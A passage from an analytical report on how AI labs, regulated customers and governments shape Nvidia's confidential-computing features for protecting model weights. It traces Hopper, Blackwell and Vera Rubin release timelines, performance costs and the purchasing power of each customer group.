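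Procurement gives a government more direct leverage, because it can refuse to buy a product that lacks a feature. The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it buys, but leaves the details to the department. According to elsiejang1, the programme for exporting American AI has a similar weakness, because it requires companies to describe how they will secure the systems they export but gives no specific guidance on hardware.

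Permits and leases could serve the same purpose. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an order offering federal land for AI data centres, with security conditions that included protecting model weights. The Trump administration revoked the order in July 2025, when it set out to speed up data centre permits. Such conditions apply to whoever builds the data centre, so they would affect chip vendors only through what the builder buys. A change of government can also remove them before a chip designed in response is ready.

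The *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that same month, called for technical standards for high-security data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies. Vendors could use such standards to learn what the government intends to buy. But in August 2026 IFP was still recommending that agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that the work was far from finished.

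Another part of the plan could reduce demand for confidential accelerators by encouraging models that anyone can download. The plan favors these models partly because many businesses and governments have data they can't send to the vendor of a closed model. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't need to protect its data from an outside host or keep the model's weights secret.

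An advance purchase commitment would address the vendor's risk most directly. Before the chip exists, the buyer promises to buy a set number at a set price if the chips pass an agreed test. The vendor can then weigh the cost of the extra circuits against a known order. Nevo's plan contains no such promise. A government would come close to making one if it announced the specification for its secure data centres early enough and backed it with funding. The main difficulty is that nobody has fully written the test for SL5.

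### A common format for releasing keys

Shared standards can also cover software, where agreement is quicker because no new hardware has to be manufactured. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding when a model's weights may be decrypted on someone else's machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a response to customers who insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control. Once the weights leave the lab's servers, a contract may forbid copying them, but the lab has no technical means of enforcing it.

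Under the standard, the model's owner signs a list of conditions that the receiving machine must meet. As in Nvidia's and Anthropic's designs, a key broker checks attestations before it releases the decryption key to the protected program. Each attestation must include a one-time value from the broker, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The owner can later withdraw access if the conditions change.

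OPAQUE adds a common format to those designs so that a lab does not have to negotiate a new arrangement with every customer and cloud. The standard works with attestation that existing chips provide, so it puts little pressure on vendors to add hardware.

OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. The demonstration that outsiders can run shows much less because, as Pogorelec explains, it puts the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process on one computer, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU.

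OPAQUE acknowledges that even on real hardware, a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip. Extracting a key is the kind of physical attack that RAND and the SL5 Task Force want new hardware to resist, and a software standard can't provide that resistance.

### Chips that enforce rules

Some AI governance researchers want accelerators to do more than keep secrets. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes "flexHEG" chips that could enforce international agreements, for example by limiting the size of training runs. The accelerator and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor that inspects everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the chip would erase its secrets and permanently disable itself.

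The same hardware could ensure that weights leave a chip only in encrypted form, and Petrie and colleagues call the design an extended form of confidential computing. They expected the research to take several years. A vendor that built a flexHEG chip would meet much of what the labs have asked for, but it would have to sell customers a chip that might block their workloads.

Nvidia has publicly rejected that idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that Nvidia's GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a control built into the hardware that someone other than the user can trigger is a permanent flaw for attackers to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found weaknesses. He contrasted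 such controls with optional software that the user controls, such as the function that wipes a lost phone. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to publish the post, since Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China.

Petrie and colleagues had anticipated the fear of backdoors. Their chips would send nothing out without the owner's permission, anyone could inspect the design, and new rules would need signatures from several parties. An owner could also fall back permanently on a minimal set of rules. These measures protect against secret access better than against outside control. In one version, the chip stops working unless its owner installs approved updates, perhaps every three months, which is hard to distinguish from the kind of switch Reber ruled out.

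Nvidia objects to control by outsiders, not to the features that labs and hospitals want. It already sells attestation and encrypted memory transfers, and it might accept even the kill switch that Richard Ho of OpenAI asked for if the customer alone controlled it. A government that asked only for stronger protection of the customer's own secrets would therefore have a much better chance of cooperation. Nvidia would also bring its own influence to any negotiation, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sits on the president's council of science advisers.

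### The risk of deciding too early

A mandate could also fix the wrong design in place. If the United States had made NIST's February 2023 guidance law, the law would have required TEEs on processors but not on accelerators. A legislature might also enact a view that specialists dispute. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about the top security levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

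The usual answer is to require a result and let the vendor choose how to achieve it. Thiergart and colleagues mostly do this, requiring that the host be unable to read the accelerator's protected memory without specifying how engineers should prevent it. This leaves room for better designs but makes the test harder to define. A vendor deciding whether to use chip area for tamper protection needs to know which attacks the examiners will try, and both RAND's report and the draft standard are least exact on this point.

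Purchasing rules carry less of this risk than a law covering every chip. If the government specifies a feature for a few thousand accelerators in its own data centres and the feature turns out badly, it can change the next order, and other customers are unaffected. However, a vendor may decline to alter its main chip for an order that small, and might instead offer a separate security processor or a special enclosure. Those could arrive sooner, but they would not change the accelerators that labs rent elsewhere.

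## Which features arrived, when, and whether they match the requests

Nvidia has built confidential computing into three generations of accelerators: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Their dates and published limits allow a rough test of who influenced the company's plans. If the AI labs' public requests of 2024 and 2025 changed the hardware, the features they wanted should be missing from earlier designs and present in later ones. If banks and hospitals were the main influence, the features should have come earlier and suited smaller models. If neither group has enough influence without governments or shared standards, the chips should still lack protection against state-backed attackers.

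### Hopper: one GPU, then eight

Nvidia announced the H100, the first Hopper chip, in March 2022 and began selling it late that year. Customers got early-access software for its confidential mode in July 2023. Nvidia formally released the software in February 2024, three months before OpenAI's first public request. That release supported a single H100 assigned to one virtual machine, according to Nvidia (2024).

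Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) invited customers to try confidential H100 machines on Azure from 15 November 2023. Hande reports that the machines became generally available in September 2024, at first in one American and one European region. According to Su, Azure was the first cloud provider to offer them. A generally available cloud product that used the H100's confidential mode therefore arrived nearly two years after the chip first went on sale.

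In this mode, the GPU can't read the protected memory of the virtual machine that uses it. Instead, the driver, the software that controls the GPU, encrypts each piece of data and puts it in the bounce buffer, an area of memory that both can access. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it inside the chip. The driver and the GPU both count the messages, and the encryption of each message depends on the count. If an attacker records a message and resends it, the count no longer matches and decryption fails.

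A frontier model needs many GPUs, so Nvidia added a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one virtual machine controls eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. The release dates from about spring 2025, since it supports Ubuntu 25.04, which came out that April. The mode encrypts traffic over PCIe, the standard connection between processor and GPU, but not over NVLink, the faster connection between the GPUs. Nvidia wrote in its announcement that it had removed NVLink encryption "to improve performance".

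This was a step back from what Nvidia had described two years earlier. In its first white paper on the H100's confidential mode, Nvidia had named NVLink alongside PCIe as a connection that an attacker might tap, and said the chip had encryption engines on every path in and out. A user on Nvidia's developer forum asked in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* whether a physical attack could now expose data on NVLink. The reply was yes, though NVLink is proprietary and equipment for decoding its signals may be hard to get. These obstacles would hinder a dishonest technician more than an intelligence service.

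### Blackwell: encrypted links

Nvidia presented Blackwell in March 2024, two months before OpenAI's post, and began shipping it around the end of that year. Confidential computing again came later than the chip. In July 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* still listed Blackwell as forthcoming and described Nvidia as adding software support gradually.

The main improvement is that Blackwell encrypts NVLink. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode in which one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs, with every connection between them encrypted. Nvidia's release for the B200 allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, but by July 2026 the company listed eight for both the B200 and the newer B300.

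Blackwell can also work without the bounce buffer. Under an industry standard called TDISP, a virtual machine checks a device and then admits it to the virtual machine's trusted execution environment (TEE). The GPU can then read the machine's protected memory directly, while circuits at each end encrypt the connection. This is faster because it avoids copying data into a shared area and out again. It requires a compatible processor, suitable firmware and support from any switch in between. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this method as a future option.

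Fifteen months after OpenAI's request, they explained why customers need these features by citing the European GDPR and two American laws, HIPAA for health data and GLBA for financial data. They also mentioned countries' investment in their own AI and the "valuable model IP" in new data centres, but not AI labs as such.

Support for a whole rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs followed in October 2026, in the same announcement as Confidential Bare Metal. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that Google would be among the first to offer it, on bare-metal machines. Google also made confidential virtual machines with a smaller Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, generally available that month. ServerNews names Vertebrae, Polaris Cloud and Confidential Core AI as customers for those machines, and none of them is a frontier developer.

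### Vera Rubin: a whole rack

Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026. VentureBeat calls it the first platform with confidential computing across a whole rack, and reports that it encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Nvidia makes both the GPUs and the Vera processors in this protected system, whereas Hopper relied on Intel or AMD for the processors. The eight-GPU Rubin servers still use Intel- or AMD-type processors. A separate networking chip can encrypt traffic leaving the rack at up to 800 gigabits per second (Nvidia, 2026).

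It is hard to say when Vera Rubin arrived because Nvidia announced its production in January, March and May 2026, as GamesBeat pointed out. Customers received the first samples in February, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. By the summer, Nvidia reported that racks were running at five cloud providers and that some customers were testing them, and it planned production shipments for the autumn. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) reports general availability at Oracle on 27 October, and Google planned to follow in November.

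Customers who can rent the rack can't necessarily use its confidential mode. Oracle is not among the eleven cloud providers that Nvidia named in May as adopting confidential computing, and Sina does not name it among the supporters in October either. Confidential Hopper and Blackwell machines each became generally available at a large cloud provider close to two years after the first chips shipped. The same delay would make confidential Vera Rubin racks generally available in 2028, though they may arrive sooner because Nvidia designed this platform for confidential computing at rack scale.

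| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2022 | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| First shipped | Late 2022 | Around the end of 2024 | Samples in February 2026, production from autumn |
| Confidential software | Early access July 2023, formal release February 2024 | Documented by August 2025 | Planned from the start; date of first use unclear |
| Confidential machines generally available in a large cloud | September 2024, Azure | October 2026, Google Cloud | Unclear |
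| Largest protected unit | 8 GPUs, with unencrypted links between them | 8 GPUs with encrypted links; a 72-GPU rack from October 2026 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors, with encrypted links |

AMD has no comparable series of releases. Its processors protect the processor side of Azure's confidential H100 machines, but according to elsiejang1, its Instinct accelerators have no TEE of their own, only an encrypted channel to the processor's TEE. AMD can therefore protect weights better on their way to the accelerator than once they are there. OpenAI signed an agreement for several generations of these chips in October 2025, so it evidently did not require a TEE on the accelerator to buy them.

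### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential mode slows a GPU in two ways. The processor has to encrypt the commands it sends, which adds a small delay to each batch, and data moves more slowly between the processor and the GPU. The encryption delay matters most when batches are small, because it recurs with every batch.

In Nvidia's tests of Qwen 3.5 on B300 GPUs, throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts and replies of about 1,000 tokens each, and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The average loss across the fourteen results was 3.9%, about twice the loss implied by Nvidia's headline figure of 98% of normal speed. At one byte each, the model's 397 billion parameters take up nearly 400 gigabytes, more than the 288 gigabytes of memory on a single B300, so the test must have included traffic between GPUs.

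Nvidia also adapted open-source inference software to reduce these losses. In one change, the GPU replays a recorded series of commands, so the CPU doesn't have to encrypt and send each one. Another keeps the copying of finished tokens from delaying the next calculation. A vendor can make changes like these long after the chip's design is final.

*OpenPcc* (2026) provides an independent but narrower measurement for Hopper. The researchers built a confidential inference service on an H100 and an Intel processor and ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their software, which checks attestations and encrypts users' requests, added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's computing time for each request, on top of the slowdown from the hardware's confidential mode. The model fits on one GPU, so the result doesn't cover the links between GPUs that a frontier model depends on. *OpenPcc* contrasts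 its service with a system based on homomorphic encryption that produces about 0.2 tokens per second.

A loss of 3.9% is small for one server but noticeable for a frontier developer. According to 24/7 Wall St., OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. If that cluster had the same 3.9% loss in confidential mode, OpenAI would lose the work of about 3,900 GPUs. Nvidia gives no measurement of this loss for Vera Rubin on its product page.

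### Whether the 2024 request came in time

OpenAI's May 2024 post may have come early enough to affect Vera Rubin's hardware. If chips ship 24 to 36 months after their architecture is frozen, a request made just before a freeze in May 2024 could first affect silicon that ships between May 2026 and May 2027. Vera Rubin became generally available at Oracle almost 30 months after the request, in the middle of that range.

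Published figures provide a check on the assumed range. Customers had samples of Vera Rubin in February 2026, and a factory needs three to four months to make a chip, so the design taped out no later than about October 2025. That puts general availability at least twelve months after tape-out. OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, was on a similar schedule, with a little over a year from tape-out to large-scale deployment.

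The time from freeze to tape-out is less certain. Published estimates of the time from concept to tape-out range from 18 to 24 months on a quick schedule and from three to four years on a slow one, but none includes a date for the freeze. If the freeze comes halfway through, tape-out follows 9 to 12 months later on the quick schedule and 18 to 24 months later on the slow one. Adding the twelve months from tape-out to availability gives a total of 21 to 24 months from freeze to availability on the quick schedule and 30 to 36 on the slow one.

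With these figures, OpenAI's request could first have affected silicon that became available between February 2026 and May 2027, close to the original estimate. Counting back from Vera Rubin is more useful. On the quick schedule, Nvidia would have frozen its architecture between October 2024 and January 2025, five to eight months after OpenAI's post. On the slow schedule, it would have done so between October 2023 and April 2024, shortly before the post.

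Even the quick schedule leaves little time between OpenAI's request and the freeze. October 2025 is the latest plausible date for tape-out, and if tape-out was eight months earlier, the freeze came before the request on either schedule. The design was under way by April 2024 at the latest, so if Nvidia planned a confidential rack from the outset, OpenAI's post can't have been the reason. The post might have strengthened the case for a late addition, like the one Nvidia's engineers had managed on the H100. Nvidia could also have received an earlier private request, which this calculation can't test for.

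The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic appeared in June 2025, about four months before the latest possible tape-out for Vera Rubin. That was far too late to affect its hardware. By the same calculation, the paper could not affect the hardware of any chip available before about March 2027.

Vera Rubin's new features are better evidence of whether the labs influenced Nvidia than the dates are. The main addition is link encryption across the whole rack, which extends what Nvidia had already designed into Blackwell before OpenAI's post. This is the largest hardware improvement to arrive when a response to the labs could be expected, but the labs had hardly mentioned it in public. Microsoft's researchers had asked for it in March 2022.

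The size of the protected unit does suit frontier developers. Eight B300s hold about 2,300 gigabytes, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, so a bank would seldom need 72 protected GPUs for one model. A lab might need them to run a larger model or to get faster answers from the same one. However, Nvidia sells the 72 GPUs as a rack that works as one machine, so it would have had to protect the whole rack to offer confidential computing properly, whoever the customer was.

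### The requests, one by one

The table covers the main hardware requests from OpenAI's post and the conditions that Pattern Labs and Anthropic took from RAND's report on model weights. It also includes encrypted links between accelerators.

| Request | Who asked publicly | Status | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested identity for each GPU | OpenAI, May 2024 | Delivered, before the request | Hopper and later | Nvidia's first H100 white paper |
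| Weights encrypted until they reach the GPU | OpenAI, May 2024 | Partial: the processor's TEE decrypts them first | Hopper and Blackwell | Nvidia's speed tests |
| Encryption for chosen GPUs or groups of GPUs | OpenAI, May 2024 | Partial: the identities exist, but customers must build the rest | Hopper and later | Nvidia's first H100 white paper |
| Protected links between accelerators | Microsoft, March 2022; implied by OpenAI | Absent in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, delivered later | Blackwell (8 GPUs), Vera Rubin (rack) | Nertney and Mandakolathur; Nvidia |
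| Protection against physical attack | Pattern Labs and Anthropic, June 2025, after RAND | Partial: basic attacks only | Hopper and Blackwell | Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Weight key made and kept only inside the TEE | Pattern Labs and Anthropic, June 2025, after RAND | Absent from the standard design | Hopper and Blackwell | Nvidia's speed tests |

Nvidia destroys every copy of an H100's private identity key except the one in the chip. At each full reset, the chip generates a separate attestation key for signing its reports and certifies that key with the identity key. Nvidia can also revoke a GPU's certificate, after which Nvidia's verification service rejects the chip. The 2023 white paper described all of these features. Since OpenAI's post, Nvidia has extended attestation to the switches between GPUs and, on Vera Rubin, to the rack.

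**Encrypted weights.** Nvidia doesn't literally meet OpenAI's condition that weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, because the processor's TEE decrypts them first. A GPU carries out whatever commands the driver sends, so a malicious host that controlled the driver could order it to copy the weights out, even if only the GPU had the key. Nvidia avoids this problem by running the driver inside the processor's TEE. A GPU that trusted nothing outside itself would also have to check the commands, and researchers were still working on designs for that. Engineering difficulty explains this gap better than indifference to the labs does.

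**Chosen groups of GPUs.** Nvidia's checking service compares a GPU's report with reference values for that GPU model and driver version. It doesn't establish who owns the GPU, and OpenAI's request depends on knowing that.

A lab can check for itself that a GPU is one of its own, because the attestation report comes with the GPU's certificate, which the lab's key service could compare with a list of its machines. Apple keeps a ledger of the hardware in its Private Cloud Compute service for a similar purpose. Users' requests are easier to protect. In *OpenPcc*, a user's software checks an attestation covering both processor and GPU, then encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. The system was built on an ordinary H100 and needed no new feature from Nvidia.

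Nvidia protects against what it calls "basic physical attacks", such as a device placed on the PCIe connection to record traffic. The H100 also erases its memory before a new customer can use it, which stops someone from restarting the machine to read the previous customer's data. Nvidia's 2023 white paper and the August 2025 version, which also covers Blackwell, both put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

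Vera Rubin's links are encrypted, which should make them harder to tap. Attestation can't stop someone from opening a chip and probing it, although Nvidia writes that it ensures the system is "tamper-proof". RAND's conditions make no exception for sophisticated attacks like this.

The GPU and the driver create temporary keys for the traffic between them. The hypervisor can't read these keys, and they disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. In Nvidia's standard design, an outside service still supplies the key that decrypts the stored weights, so the design falls short of RAND's condition. A lab can move that service into a TEE, but must then find its own way to preserve the key after a restart.

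Richard Ho's September 2025 proposals came too late for any of these chips. The constant monitoring he wanted also conflicts with Nvidia's confidential mode, which turns off performance counters. A separate developer mode keeps the counters on, but Nvidia intends it for tuning programs. The networking chip in Vera Rubin systems can detect threats while programs run, but Nvidia presents this as protection for data and AI agents, not as a check on whether a model follows its rules.

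### Which gaps count against the labs' influence

A missing feature is evidence against the labs' influence only if they asked for it in time and the vendor could have built it. The clearest evidence that labs can't get whatever security they want from Nvidia seems to be the lack of protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which labs that fear foreign intelligence services need more than most banks do. However, OpenAI's 2024 post suggested research into tamper-evident systems for data centres and did not ask for a tamper-resistant GPU. RAND's report set out the stricter conditions that same month, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not repeat them until June 2025.

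Nvidia had designed both Hopper and Blackwell before any of these documents appeared, so the unchanged exclusion in August 2025 can't show that Nvidia heard the labs' request and refused it. The exclusion does show that neither labs nor regulated customers had obtained this protection privately by the time Nvidia designed Blackwell, as one would expect if ordinary customers don't provide enough demand for the most expensive security.

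Some of the missing protection is also hard to build, because a sealed enclosure must resist tools its designers may not know about. Encrypting the GPU's memory is less extreme, and engineers know how to do it because Intel and AMD processors already encrypt theirs. But a GPU reads its memory many times faster, so its encryption circuits would have to be much faster too. If Nvidia continues to leave GPU memory unencrypted, the reason is more likely to be cost or speed than a lack of technical knowledge.

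Hopper's unencrypted NVLink is better evidence of how Nvidia weighs speed against security. Nvidia says it had the encryption engines but gave up link encryption for performance, about a year after OpenAI's post. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked for encrypted links, so Nvidia did not reject a stated request, and the labs may have preferred the faster version. But the mode was meant for large models, and customers who wanted both speed and encrypted links had to wait for Blackwell.

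The lack of storage for weight keys could be evidence of weak demand, because this gap may be among the easier ones to close. The H100 already recreates the same attestation key after each full reset, so it must derive that key from a permanent secret. Nvidia might be able to derive a customer's storage key in a similar way, though it would need to restrict that key to approved software. But the missing feature is weak evidence about the labs' influence if no lab has asked for it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not.

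Chips whose architecture Nvidia froze after June 2025 will be a fairer test of the labs' influence. They could arrive from about March 2027 on a quick schedule and in 2028 on a slow one. If Nvidia still excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what these chips protect against, bad timing will no longer explain the exclusion.

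## How much each group buys, and through whom

Nvidia will take the labs' wishes into account in the chips it designs after June 2025 only if it has a reason to. A customer is well placed to change a vendor's product if it accounts for a large share of sales, can buy from another supplier, deals with the vendor directly, and will give something up for the feature, for example by paying more or accepting fewer or slower chips.

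A vendor can ignore a customer that buys little. It can also ignore a big customer that has no other supplier, or that would buy the product without the requested feature. If a customer buys through a reseller, its request may never reach the people who plan the chips.

### The names on Nvidia's invoices

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue (about 56%) came from hyperscale customers, the largest cloud and internet companies. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses.

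That figure covers several kinds of use. Meta trains its own models on the chips it buys, while Microsoft rents many of its chips to customers that include labs and banks. Chips that a lab rents from a neocloud such as CoreWeave count in the other category, so neither figure measures what labs use.

Nvidia also reports how much it sells to its largest direct customers, without naming them. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) gives the most recent figures. One customer accounted for 16% of revenue, or about $15 billion, in the quarter to July 2026. Over the first half of the fiscal year, three customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, a total of 44%.

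A direct customer buys from Nvidia but may not be the company that uses the chips. *Segment Information*, part of Nvidia's annual filing for fiscal 2026, lists server manufacturers, distributors, cloud providers and "AI model makers" among the direct customers. The customer with 16% could be a manufacturer that builds servers for several clouds. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers based in Taiwan, where many servers are made, came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

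The mention of AI model makers shows that some developers buy directly, but not how much they buy. According to Manufacturing Dive, Nvidia reported in an earlier filing that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue through both direct and indirect customers in the quarter to July 2025. OpenAI describes itself in those words. If Nvidia meant OpenAI, it was already tracing the lab's demand through other companies' orders and knew the lab was important.

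Most labs still get their accelerators through cloud providers rather than directly from the vendor. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin racks to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Azure, Oracle and Nebius, all of which rent out machines. Microsoft also rents some GPU capacity from third parties, so a lab that rents from Azure may be using a machine owned by a company it has no contract with.

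### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed account of a lab's spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the 10 November amendment lists a total of $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

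The total combines very different kinds of contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to the three largest cloud providers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains which agreements Anthropic can leave. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power while Anthropic leases the computing equipment.

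| Supplier | Amount | How firm it is | Whose accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall | Google's cloud |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall | Amazon's cloud |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to June 2033 | Firm, except for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver | Microsoft's cloud |
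| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027 | Nvidia GPUs owned by SpaceX |
| Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases | Lease | Leased equipment in data centres that partners run |
| TPU suppliers, including Google | $125 billion to $150 billion, 2028–2031 | An estimate that depends on delivery and price | TPUs |

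Adding these rows together would give a misleading total because Anthropic leaves the last one out of its table of obligations, the SpaceXAI figure is a maximum, and the amounts come from different versions of the filing. The amounts are still more reliable than the round numbers in partnership announcements because they come from a legal document for investors.

OpenAI has published less about its spending. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's finance chief, lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave and Oracle among the company's suppliers but gives no amounts. In a September 2025 letter of intent, OpenAI and Nvidia planned at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and OpenAI's agreement with AMD covers six gigawatts. Gigawatts measure how much electricity a data centre can draw, so they indicate a project's size but not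 what a lab will pay a chip vendor.

Even Anthropic's figures are a poor guide to how much it matters to Nvidia. Its deal with SpaceXAI is the only one in the table that is clearly for Nvidia hardware. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, or some $37 billion a year. That is equal to nearly 9% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, which are running at about $430 billion a year. The comparison is rough. The rent also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, which makes the share look too high, but the owner pays for the chips at the start and recovers the cost over several years, which makes it look too low. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic matters to Nvidia, but not that Nvidia depends on it.

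Anthropic probably has more influence with the companies behind Google's and Amazon's chips. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists two deals from April 2026: up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom. 22V Research (2026) later understood from a Broadcom conference call that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts from Broadcom in 2027 and 10 in 2028. Investment analysts compiled both sets of figures, and 22V warns that its timing may be imprecise. If the figures are roughly right, Anthropic is one of Broadcom's most important customers for AI chips.

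### Counting the same chip twice

When Anthropic rents a GPU from a cloud provider, the same machine appears in several companies' accounts. Nvidia records a sale to the server maker or the provider. The provider records the purchase as an investment and adds Anthropic's promise to pay to its backlog, which is the total value of its signed but unfulfilled contracts. Anthropic reports the promise as a commitment. Adding one figure from each company would therefore count the machine three times.

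Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion backlog at Amazon's cloud business. Treating the whole backlog as Amazon's own buying power and then adding Anthropic's $110 billion would count that money twice. Similarly, the 5 gigawatts that 22V attributes to Broadcom in 2027 may include some of the 3.5 gigawatts that InterCapital lists, so adding those figures could also double-count capacity.

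Influence over chip vendors depends on who chooses the machine. If Amazon buys servers for a pool that any customer can use, Amazon decides whether the servers need a security feature. If it builds a cluster for Anthropic alone, Anthropic may have set the requirements even though Amazon pays the supplier. The published amounts don't distinguish between these cases.

Anthropic Direct brings the lab closer to the hardware, though the lab still mostly leases it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes one arrangement, based on contracts attached to the S-1. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and can take up to $42 billion of the rent as interest-bearing notes instead of cash. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes another arrangement, based on reports in June 2026, in which investors would lend about $36 billion to a company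 created to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. It was unclear at the time whether that deal had closed. In both cases the owner of the chips mainly provides finance and the lab is the only intended user, so the lab has a much better opportunity to specify what it wants.

Some developers own their accelerators. Meta buys Nvidia's systems for its own models, and SpaceX owns both the GPUs its AI division uses to train Grok and those it rents to Anthropic. Meta and SpaceX can therefore deal with Nvidia directly. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs whose public requests are best known, have relied heavily on machines that belong to others.

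### What banks, hospitals and governments spend

Spending by regulated customers is much harder to measure. Nvidia does not report its sales to banks, hospitals or government bodies as a group, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate of what they spend on accelerators. The closest figure is the $47.5 billion in sales to customers other than the hyperscale companies.

That is far more than regulated customers could have spent within the category. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the category includes national AI projects, regional neoclouds, businesses' own equipment and data centres with no outside connection (Fortune, 2026). The neoclouds' share could be very large, and they rent to labs and AI start-ups as well as to banks.

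Regulated customers' demand could exceed $47.5 billion, because that figure leaves out what they rent from Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon. For example, the Royal Bank of Canada planned to use Microsoft's first confidential H100 machines, which would have counted as hyperscale sales.

If regulated customers accounted for a tenth of the $47.5 billion, they would have spent $4.75 billion in the quarter, or about 4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If they accounted for a third, their share of that revenue would be about 15%, similar to that of Nvidia's largest direct customer. Nothing published shows which assumption is closer. Even the higher spending would be spread over thousands of organisations that don't negotiate together.

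Kress expected customers outside the hyperscale group to make up roughly half of the data-centre business. Their purchases grew by 195% in the year to October, compared with 110% for the data-centre business as a whole. This gives Nvidia good reason to design for them, and many of those that run disconnected data centres probably care about security. But some of the growth came from neoclouds expanding to serve AI companies, so regulated customers don't account for all of it.

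Spending on confidential computing is even less certain. Every recent Nvidia data-centre GPU includes the circuits for it, whether or not the customer turns on confidential mode, so GPU sales don't measure demand for the feature. A useful estimate would require data on how many hours accelerators spend in confidential mode and who pays for them, which Nvidia and the large cloud providers don't publish. Sales forecasts for confidential computing as a whole would not settle the question either, because they can include CPUs, software and consulting that need no accelerator.

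### What a slower fleet costs

The cost of a security feature depends on the size of the fleet and on what the owner would do without the feature. If a lab has accelerators worth $10 billion and a security mode cuts their throughput by 5%, the lab loses capacity worth $500 million. To restore its original output, it would need about $526 million more equipment, since $10 billion divided by 0.95 is about $10.526 billion.

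A bank with a $10 million cluster, about three current racks, would give up capacity worth $500,000. The same calculation with smaller losses, including the average of 3.9% in Nvidia's tests of one large model, gives:

| Loss of throughput | Lab with a $10 billion fleet | Bank with a $10 million cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 million | $500,000 |
| 3.9% | $390 million | $390,000 |
| 1% | $100 million | $100,000 |
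| 0.1% | $10 million | $10,000 |

The bank and the lab each lose 5% of their capacity to the mode. If the bank can't put customers' records on an unprotected GPU, it gives up $500,000 of capacity to be able to use the remaining $9.5 million. The lab could run its whole fleet without the mode, so it gives up $500 million only to make theft less likely. Assuming a theft would cost the lab $20 billion, the mode must cut the chance of theft over the fleet's lifetime by 2.5 percentage points to be worth its cost. If the mode slowed the GPUs by 1% instead of 5%, half a percentage point would be enough.

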